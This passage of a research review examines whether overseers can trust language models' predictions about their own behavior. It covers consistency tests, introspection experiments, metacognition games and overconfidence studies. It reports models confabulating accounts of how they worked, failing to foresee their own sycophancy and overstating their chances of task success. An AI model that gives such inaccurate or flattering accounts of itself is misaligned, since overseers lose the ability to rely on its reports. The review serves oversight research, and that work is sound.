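At 85%, a consistent result raises the estimate by about one percentage point, and an inconsistent one lowers it by about eight. The changes differ in size because the estimates after the test, averaged over all the models, must equal the overseer's starting estimate of 0.30. A result that nearly every model gets therefore can't move the estimate far, while a rare one can. This makes inconsistency a useful warning even when consistency provides almost no reassurance.

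At 90%, the test result gives no information about whether a model is accurate, and above 90%, consistency is slight evidence that it is inaccurate. If every inaccurate model gave a constant answer, all 700 would pass, and the chance that a consistent model is accurate would fall to 0.28.

The starting figures are invented, but a higher prior would not make consistency stronger evidence of accuracy. Passing the test multiplies the odds of accuracy by $P(C \mid A)/P(C \mid \neg A)$, which is 3 in the first case and 1.06 in the second, regardless of the prior. In the second case, an overseer who began at 0.60 would end at 0.61. The argument therefore works only if inaccurate models are inconsistent fairly often, as the third premise states.

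### Do wrong answers vary more than right ones?

Ordinary questions with known answers offer a direct test of that premise, and some of the results favor it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence on the same general topic in front of each question and looked at whether the answers shifted. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for instance, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They sampled 30 answers with and without such sentences from each of 16 models, and scored consistency as

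$$\text{consistency} = 1 - d(p, q)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of a model's answers to the plain question, $q$ is the distribution with the extra sentences added, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are, from 0 (identical) to 1.

They then measured how well this score separated correct from incorrect answers, and compared it with agreement when they repeated or reworded the question and with the confidence the model stated. The AUROCs, averaged over the 16 models, were:

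| Benchmark | Added context | Repeated question | Reworded question | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
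| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

On most of these benchmarks, wrong answers clearly varied more than right ones. Agreement among answers predicted correctness far better than the models' stated confidence, which was close to useless. Rewording the question worked slightly less well than repeating it. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the language models that write the paraphrases sometimes change the meaning.

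The statistics questions are the exception, and probably the most instructive result. Wu and colleagues found a sizable cluster of these questions that models tended to answer wrongly in every context, and attributed the errors to shared misconceptions. Consistency was barely better than chance at picking out correct answers. They warn that a model "can be consistent and still wrong".

The forum post reports an even closer match between stability and accuracy. Its author had Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast work out the total playing time in a season of eight sports leagues, asking each question five times. Across 64 sets of five answers, the stability of the answers explained 94% of the variation in their average accuracy. This is partly built into the measures, because most answers were nearly right, and one bad answer among five both lowers the average accuracy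 and increases the spread. The five sets furthest from the trend came from the two leagues with the least web coverage, and four of them were more consistent than their accuracy warranted. In some of these, the model lacked the true number of games in the season, guessed too high every time and arrived at similar wrong totals.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They gave science and trivia questions to four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and tested a detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and flags a question when the answers are spread over many groups. When the errors were inconsistent, the detector separated them from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. With self-consistent errors, its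 AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, mostly below chance (0.5), so it tended to rate the errors as more trustworthy than the correct answers. This can happen because correct answers sometimes vary a little in meaning, while self-consistent errors by definition never do.

The failure also follows almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by the property that the detector measures. The frequency of self-consistent errors matters more. On the science questions, they counted both types of error in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. In the Bayesian example, greater capability moved these models from the 30% case toward the 85% case. The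 models date from 2024, so the proportions may be different now.

Asking a model to judge its finished answer helped somewhat. The probability it gave to the answer being true had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 for detecting self-consistent errors, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for other errors.

Rewording a question may expose some errors that repeating it does not, but a few rewordings may not be enough. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 30 paraphrases of each question, along with different instructions and sampling settings. It separates confident errors that at least one variant corrects from those that none corrects, and reports that existing detection methods struggle with the second type. Even for the correctable errors, a median of only 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer from a Gemma model and 13% from a Llama model. At those rates,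 five paraphrases would all miss the right answer roughly 40% to 50% of the time. An overseer would still see a warning if the wrong answers differed from each other, but the study's error labels stabilized only after about ten paraphrases.

Self-predictions are like factual answers in that both can be right or wrong, but the link between consistency and correctness may be weaker for self-predictions than the factual benchmarks suggest. Consistency tracks correctness on factual questions for a good reason. A well-known fact appears many times in the training text without contradiction, so the model learns to give it in any context, while obscure facts leave more room for guessing. The training text has no such record of what a new model will do when a user asks for something it has never seen, because the model did not exist when people wrote the text. The text does contain a great deal about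 how AI systems in general behave or ought to behave, and a model could repeat that just as consistently whether or not it applied.

### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers have studied this problem for longer, under the heading of testimony and coherence. In 1946, C. I. Lewis considered "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the passage. Each report alone may be weak evidence. But there are so many possible false stories that witnesses who were making things up would hardly ever choose the same one, so their agreement makes the story very probable. Lewis compared chance agreement on a false story to drawing the one white marble from a very large number several times in a row.

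His reasoning is the third premise applied to people, and it depends on the number of possible stories. Many self-predictions have only two possible answers. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would give five matching answers one time in sixteen. If it answered "yes" 90% of the time regardless of what it was going to do, all five answers would match 59% of the time, and at 97% they would match 86% of the time. A habit of saying yes is therefore enough to produce the pessimistic case in the Bayesian example. Asking for a probability or a rate allows more room for disagreement, but less than it seems if the model favors a few round numbers.

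Lewis also required the witnesses to be independent. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two reports that $A$ is true, the odds on $A$ after hearing both are

$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, A)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A)}$$

If independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time, each one who supports a claim multiplies its odds by 1.5, so five who agree raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.88. A second witness who only repeats the first would say the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so the second report leaves the odds unchanged.

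Independent reports must also each carry some information for their agreement to count as evidence. If each report by itself leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged, and the reports are independent given the truth about $A$, every fraction after the first equals 1 and their agreement leaves the probability unchanged too. This contradicts the philosopher Laurence BonJour's view that agreement could make reports credible even if none of them had any credibility alone. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, discusses Lewis's view that coherence can amplify credibility but cannot create it, and observes that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality but is usually not true. An overseer therefore needs some reason to think a single self-prediction carries information before any number of matching ones can help.

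One model's answers all come from the same weights, the numbers set during training, so whatever makes the first answer wrong may well make the others wrong too. Repetition can still be informative in some cases. In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either a perfect truth-teller or a randomizer that gives a positive report with some fixed probability, regardless of the facts. A randomizer will eventually contradict itself, so repeated agreement suggests that the source is not one. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science are much more often biased than random. A researcher who computes a misleading correlation and reruns the same command will get the same number, which adds no new evidence.

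The difference is easy to calculate for a self-prediction. Suppose it is an even bet whether a model will refuse a certain request, and there is a chance $r$ that the model is a truth-teller about this. If it is not, it says "I would refuse" with probability $a$ whatever it will do. If it randomizes afresh each time, the probability that it will refuse after it has said so $k$ times is

$$\frac{r + (1-r)\,a^k}{r + 2(1-r)\,a^k}$$

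With $r = 0.30$ and $a = 0.5$, one such answer raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.65, and five raise it to 0.94. If the unreliable model instead has a fixed bias, it gives the same answer every time, so $a$ replaces $a^k$ and the probability stays at 0.65 however many answers it gives.

Language models' errors seem to be partly random and partly fixed. Sampling adds randomness, which is why consistency tracks correctness on many benchmarks, but their self-consistent errors look like fixed bias. Changing the context seems to make a model's answers slightly more independent, since added sentences beat plain repetition by 0.015 to 0.08 in AUROC on all six benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used. Using a different model increases independence more. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, and Tan and colleagues detected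 such errors better by adding signals from inside a second model. The minor variants that Perez and Long would compare are not very independent, because they share most of their training data. Agreement between two unrelated models is better evidence for a fact about the world, but a second model asked about the first one's behavior is not making a self-prediction.

Results about coherence in general are even less encouraging. Bovens and Hartmann's *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* considers sets of different claims from independent, partly reliable sources. It shows that no ranking of such sets by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is at least as likely to be true, other things being equal. The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia outlines it, uses two sets of three claims. One set is more probable when the sources are not very reliable and the other when they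 are, so any fixed ranking is wrong in one case. An overseer who ranked models by how well their self-predictions fit together would face the same difficulty, since the right ranking could depend on a reliability that nobody has measured.

Some philosophers resist this conclusion. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, most cases of higher coherence were also cases of higher probability, for nearly all the established measures of coherence. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) approaches the problem with a theory that judges coherence by how well claims explain one another, and defends the idea that coherent reports give strong reason for belief. But this defense also concerns independent reports, which a single model doesn't supply. Philosophers disagree less about the negative role of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that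 incoherence among our beliefs is often a good reason to consider revising them, which fits the asymmetry in the Bayesian example.

### Liars who keep to their story

People nevertheless find coherence persuasive. According to Schubert and Olsson's *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (2013), experiments suggest that jurors handle large amounts of conflicting evidence by looking for the most coherent account. Many people also take a changing story as a sign of lying, though in research on repeated interviews, liars' accounts have generally been about as consistent as truthful ones, and sometimes more so. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall explain this by saying that liars try to repeat what they said last time, while truthful people reconstruct the event from memory and so add some details and lose others. Interviewers tend to detect lies better by asking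 questions that a liar has not prepared for, or by comparing the story with evidence that the liar does not know they have.

Something similar can happen even when a self-prediction isn't a lie. A model with a stock answer can repeat it, while a model that estimates its chances from the details of the task each time may give slightly different numbers. The less consistent model's predictions could then be more informative.

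### From evidence to trust

Even if the third premise is true, how far consistency justifies checking a model less also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A more basic problem is that finding out whether 30% or 85% of inaccurate self-predictors are consistent requires comparing predictions with behavior. Where overseers can do that, they can measure accuracy directly and have less need of consistency. Consistency is supposed to help in the remaining settings, where overseers can only assume that the same percentage applies.

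That assumption would be safer if we knew how models make their self-predictions. A model that used information about its own workings might make scattered errors where it lacked that information, so its consistency would fall along with its accuracy. But if it relied on general beliefs about what AI systems do, its answers could stay just as consistent in a new setting where those beliefs were wrong.

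## Introspection or general knowledge of AI: where self-predictions come from

Suppose a model says, however the question is worded, that it would keep a correct answer if a user objected. It could make that prediction in at least four ways. It might have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks. It might use self-simulation, running the case internally and reporting the result. It might rely on a record of its past behavior, such as examples in its training data. Or it might apply a general picture of how AI assistants act.

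If a developer then retrains the model and it starts giving in to users, the source of the prediction begins to matter:

| Source | Would the prediction change when the model changes? | When is it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | Yes, if the access covers what changed | When the model reads the information correctly |
| Self-simulation | Yes, if the simulation uses the same machinery as the behavior | When the case is short enough to run internally |
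| Record of past behavior | Only once someone updates the record | While the behavior stays the same |
| General picture of AI assistants | No | When this model behaves like a typical one |

A model can give the same self-prediction across twenty rewordings of a question whether the prediction comes from introspection, general knowledge of AI, or another source. An overseer wants this consistency, but also wants the prediction to change when the model's behavior changes, and rewording the question doesn't test that.

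### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Binder and colleagues ran the founding experiment on whether models can introspect in 2024, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now long out of date. They reasoned that a model with privileged access to itself should predict its own behavior better than a second model can, even if the second model has been trained on the first one's behavior. By their definition, a model's correct report of a fact about itself counts as introspection if a stronger model, given the first one's training data and the same question, does not report the fact correctly. "I am GPT-4o" is unlikely to qualify, because the developer probably put it in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could qualify, unless the training data held enough negative feedback for another model to infer it.

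Binder and colleagues asked models hypothetical questions about their own behavior, such as what the second character of their response would be if they had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They suspect that a model does this by self-simulation, first arriving at "Fuji" and then extracting the second letter, before it writes anything. Other questions concerned properties such as whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers did not let the models write out any reasoning before predicting.

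Before any training in self-prediction, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common response. The researchers then gave each model self-prediction training, which is fine-tuning on questions about its own behavior paired with the correct answers. They used about 30,000 examples from six sets of tasks and tested the models on six other sets, though the models had to predict the same kinds of properties in both. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

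For the main comparison, they trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior:

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability can't explain the gap. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama leveled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

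The trained models also learned to estimate how likely their different responses were, even though their training examples gave only the most likely one. If a model asked for an animal would answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On an animal-naming task, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while training on another model's behavior cut it only to 21.3.

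The test closest to what an overseer needs checked whether a model's self-predictions keep up when its behavior changes. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behavior, but none of the new examples asked for a prediction. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. If the model had relied on a fixed record of its past behavior, the old behavior should have been the more frequent match, though nearly two-thirds of the predictions still missed the new behavior.

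The method failed on longer outputs. Trained models did no better than always guessing the most common response when they predicted the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Self-simulation would explain this, since a model might be able to work out one word internally but probably not a whole story. The training also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

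The advantage models have in predicting themselves held for the second letter of a word but disappeared for sycophancy. This failure matters more for oversight than any of the successes, because people have reason to worry about sycophancy. When asked whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or an "Are you sure?", Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted it with 76.5%. Both beat the 50% baseline, so the behavior was predictable, but Llama had no special insight into it.

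Later versions of the comparison have mostly produced similar results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses and each other's. Each model's predictions about the other were as accurate as the other's predictions about itself. Zeng and colleagues improved self-prediction in three families of open models by rewarding correct predictions through reinforcement learning, but found no consistent sign that the gains came from privileged access.

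Zeng and colleagues also give an example from two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both correctly answered 623 to a simple arithmetic problem, and both predicted that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. The same wrong prediction from both models could reflect a shared belief that capable models ignore distractions, although one example is weak evidence for that.

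### Comparing a model with its near twin

Even a clear advantage in self-prediction might not come from introspection, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama's behavior poorly because their training data and designs differed. If so, a model almost identical to Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave them no extra training. Some were near twins, such as versions of the model OLMo that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. The researchers took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the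 probabilities the model assigns to the sentences themselves:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. If model $A$ can introspect, its replies should follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a near twin $B$:

$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_A) > r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B)$$

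A model's replies predicted its twin's probabilities about as well as its own, and no correlation exceeded 0.25, even when the replies and probabilities came from the same model. After an adjustment for how similar the models were, the same-model correlations were slightly lower than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even on random strings of words, where there was no correct answer to make the models agree.

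The models understood the questions and usually identified the grammatical sentence by either measure. Their replies therefore showed knowledge of English, but no special knowledge of the model giving them. A model's self-predictions could similarly be accurate and consistent because they describe what most models do.

This is a null result on untrained open models, and Song and colleagues accept that larger closed models might do better. The objection also only partly applies to Binder and colleagues' altered-behavior test, because that test compares two versions of one model. But a consistent prediction should count as evidence about a particular model only after a cross-prediction test shows that the model predicts the behavior better than a nearly identical model does. Blandfort and Pawar use another control, a forecast based on how other models behave, and consider it stronger than a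 rival trained on a limited set of examples.

### What should count as introspection?

Part of the dispute is over what "introspection" means. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with the example of hunger: you know whether you are hungry without having to watch your own behavior. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition that does not require privileged access. Under their definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report.

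This definition still excludes many self-reports. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to describe how it had written a poem about elephants, its answer included reading the poem aloud several times. It cannot do that, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the answer imitated what human writers say. They are more willing to call it introspection when a model correctly infers its own temperature from the style of text it has just written, because the temperature affected that style.

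Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. Under their definition, introspection must give more reliable information about an internal state than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

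To test whether models can report their own sampling temperature, researchers had four GPT and Gemini models write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or one with no such instruction, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then say whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. Their answers were very consistent, but they depended on the instruction instead of the temperature. The researchers also gave models each other's sentences. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and accuracy was no better than chance in either case.

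The clause about cost matters to an overseer because self-predictions are most useful where running the real case is impractical. If a model has to write out its response and inspect it, an outsider could run the same model and do the same, as Li (2024) also points out in *Introspective Interpretability*. Even internal self-simulation saves an overseer little when the task is to predict the second letter of a word, because the overseer could run the model once and check. It would be much more useful for a task that takes hours, but Binder and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it to work there.

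Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which requires a model's report to depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The report must also come from second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". They think Binder and colleagues' result can satisfy only the first, because a model that simulates its own response is doing its ordinary processing and need not represent that processing as its own.

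Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers have computed from its internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models or better. In the other, researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, which changed only the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an internal intervention in this condition too, and they still could not tell the two cases apart when "a change to the prompt" was one of the options. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual, without any information about what it was.

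The second condition seems less important for oversight than the first. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity passes a threshold. They would not count this as introspection, but an overseer would find such an alarm useful if it worked. The overseer needs the report to depend on this model's state and to identify that state correctly.

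### Games that ask for no self-report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, requires models to act on what they know about themselves, so a stock self-description is of no use to them. The approach comes from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a trial they are unsure of.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, trying to maximize the team's correct answers. A record of earlier questions shows how good the teammate is. A separate baseline test identifies the questions the model would get right, and a model that can sense its own confidence should keep those. But a model could also simply pass the teammate any question that would look hard to anyone, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also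 controlled for their own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these adjustments, many of the 17 models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the relation was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model when Ackerman replaced correctness with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the answer options in the baseline test. A model can use a confidence signal well even if that signal poorly predicts whether its answer is correct. Newer models generally did better, though the newest one tested dated from August 2025.

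Outward signs of difficulty often influenced a model's decision to pass on a question as much as its own confidence did, and they could mislead it. Several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted passing were associated with higher accuracy. This is the kind of mistake to expect if a model relies on a general idea of which questions are hard that doesn't match its own abilities.

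The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its answer. It resembles retaking an exam without remembering your answers but knowing which ones were wrong. If the answer that comes to mind is the one you gave before, you should pick another. Ackerman told models that their previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. As a control, he told them that the answer had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. If $c_{\text{wrong}}$ and $c_{\text{lost}}$ are the shares of answers that change in the two conditions, the score is

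$$\text{lift} = \frac{c_{\text{wrong}} - c_{\text{lost}}}{1 - c_{\text{lost}}}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game scores 0.5. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Some may have done so without anticipating their own answers, by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making their choices noisier. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both sets of questions only for GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1. Even the more successful models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, even though confident answers should be the easiest to anticipate and avoid. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the games, reports that instructing models more insistently to change their answers raised the rate by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

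The games provide some of the better evidence that models have usable information about themselves without special training. They don't show that a model uses this information when someone asks it for a self-prediction. Showing that would require the same model's stated predictions to match which cases it keeps and which it passes on, after controlling for everything an outsider could see in the question.

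### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

Researchers who can inspect a model's internals can test more directly whether a self-prediction and the behavior it describes have a common cause. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had random weights on five features, such as noise and price, so the model could not infer them from common sense. The training data included the choices but not the weights. In a separate context, the model then had to state how much each feature had counted.

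Early in training, the model's choices already fitted the intended weights well (correlation 0.82), but the weights it stated correlated only 0.25 with those its choices implied. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained it to describe itself. Before this training, all but the smallest Qwen3 model also described their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. General knowledge can thus produce accurate self-reports as long as the model behaves in the ordinary way.

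Atkinson and colleagues next built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one described its choices accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the fine-tuned component contributed to choosing and to describing, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, but the groups overlapped, and some accurate models scored low. They suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right description for reasons unconnected to its choices. Their method can tell groups of models apart, but an overseer usually has only one model, and the method cannot establish whether that model's descriptions are connected to its choices.

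In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) also tested whether self-reports follow a change in behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if they removed some cue, such as a hint in an exam question. The training labels were based on the model's behavior before this training. Its behavior shifted slightly during training, so some labels no longer matched it. In those cases, the model's self-reports matched its current behavior 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgments of stories from Reddit and 63% for refusals.

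This happened only when the training also penalized drift from the original behavior. Without the penalty, the model drifted further, and its explanations fitted its original behavior better than its new behavior. Guo and colleagues also copied internal values from one run of the model into another. With the penalty, copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without it. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model's explanations of itself can track changes in its behavior. However, it is hard to reconcile with the failures to find privileged access on similar tasks, and it comes from models trained to explain themselves.

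In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) is more doubtful about training on out-of-date answers. He argues that if the state an answer describes no longer exists in the model, the model can reproduce the answer only by inferring it from the text. He therefore trains models to report current states that nobody could guess. Many models contain small subnetworks called experts and send each piece of text to a few of them. Geiping trains models to report, for example, which expert ranked first for a given word, a question with up to 256 possible answers. He requires that the state exist independently of the report, that the text not reveal it, and that the report change when the state changes even if the text stays the same.

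A consistency test would not check that last requirement, and an ordinary accuracy test can miss it too. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the activity of single neurons, among other internal signals. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value and left the text alone, most of the reports did not reflect the new value. The models had learned to infer the usual value from the surrounding text, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Adding overwritten values to the training largely fixed this, and it helped most on material unlike the original training text, such as Bengali.

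An equivalent test for self-predictions would change whatever makes a model refuse or give in, keep the question the same, and check whether the prediction changed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that has shown privileged access on one kind of question will have it on another.

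## Predicting success at a task

Predictions of success at a task are among the easier self-predictions to check, because a program, for example, either passes its tests or fails them. Researchers have asked models to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task, and the estimates are usually too high. Some researchers have also reworded the question to see whether the estimate changes.

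### Before starting

Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python problems, the newest models being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured overconfidence as the average prediction minus the actual success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily with general capability among the Claude models but showed no trend among the Llama or GPT models. More capable Claude models were also better at telling problems they could solve from those they could not, though most Claude models still did this less well than several Llama and GPT models.

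More recent models make the same error. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gave three models tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal, such as repairing a software project or configuring a server. The models were GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, and two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with further training. Each model estimated its chance of success after seeing only the task description.

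| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but by less than their success rates fell. On one of its tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both models may have been judging how hard the task would be for a capable agent, which would make the estimate about right for GLM-5.2 but far too high for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B did not always do this, though. On another task, it predicted 18% and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded in 29.

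Models also struggle to predict how they will do when a task combines skills. A model that gets 80% of questions right in each of two subjects should expect to get both parts of a combined question right about 64% of the time, if the two are independent. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 models from the DeepSeek, Gemini, Gemma, GPT-OSS, Kimi, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families on 112 tasks, each of which needed skills from two of eight domains. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, and none got more than 54% right. Wang's score for this is the extra error on combined tasks:

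$$\text{CCE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \Big( \lvert \hat{p}_{ab} - A_{ab} \rvert - \lvert \hat{p}_{a} - A_{a} \rvert \Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks, $\hat{p}_{ab}$ and $A_{ab}$ are the predicted and actual accuracy on the combined task, and $\hat{p}_a$ and $A_a$ are the same for its main domain alone. The score ranged from 0.43 to 0.76, so prediction errors were 43 to 76 percentage points larger for combined tasks than for a single domain. Checking a model one domain at a time would have given an overseer little warning of these larger errors.

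### After experiencing failure

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models lower their estimates after seeing themselves fail. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. All earlier offers, attempts and results stayed in the context, and the researchers instructed the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

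The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, in proportions that gave a 50% chance of success. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which problems it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract. The researchers adjusted the problem set slightly for two models released later.

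Every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50% at the ninth contract. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nevertheless learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits a lot, mostly by turning down more contracts, but became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete.

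A small change in an estimate can have this large effect on decisions if many estimates lie close to the point where a model starts to accept. Suppose a model has earned $w$ dollars so far and $u(w)$ is how much it values that total. It should be indifferent to a contract when its chance of success is the threshold $p_T$ that satisfies

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

The threshold is 0.5 if every dollar counts the same, and higher if a loss counts for more than an equal gain. All the models behaved as if losses counted for more. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a model whose estimated chance of success drops from 80% to 70% switches from accepting the task to refusing it.

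The models' decisions closely followed their stated estimates, which Barkan and colleagues take as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But each model had to give its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen a decision to fit the number it had just written.

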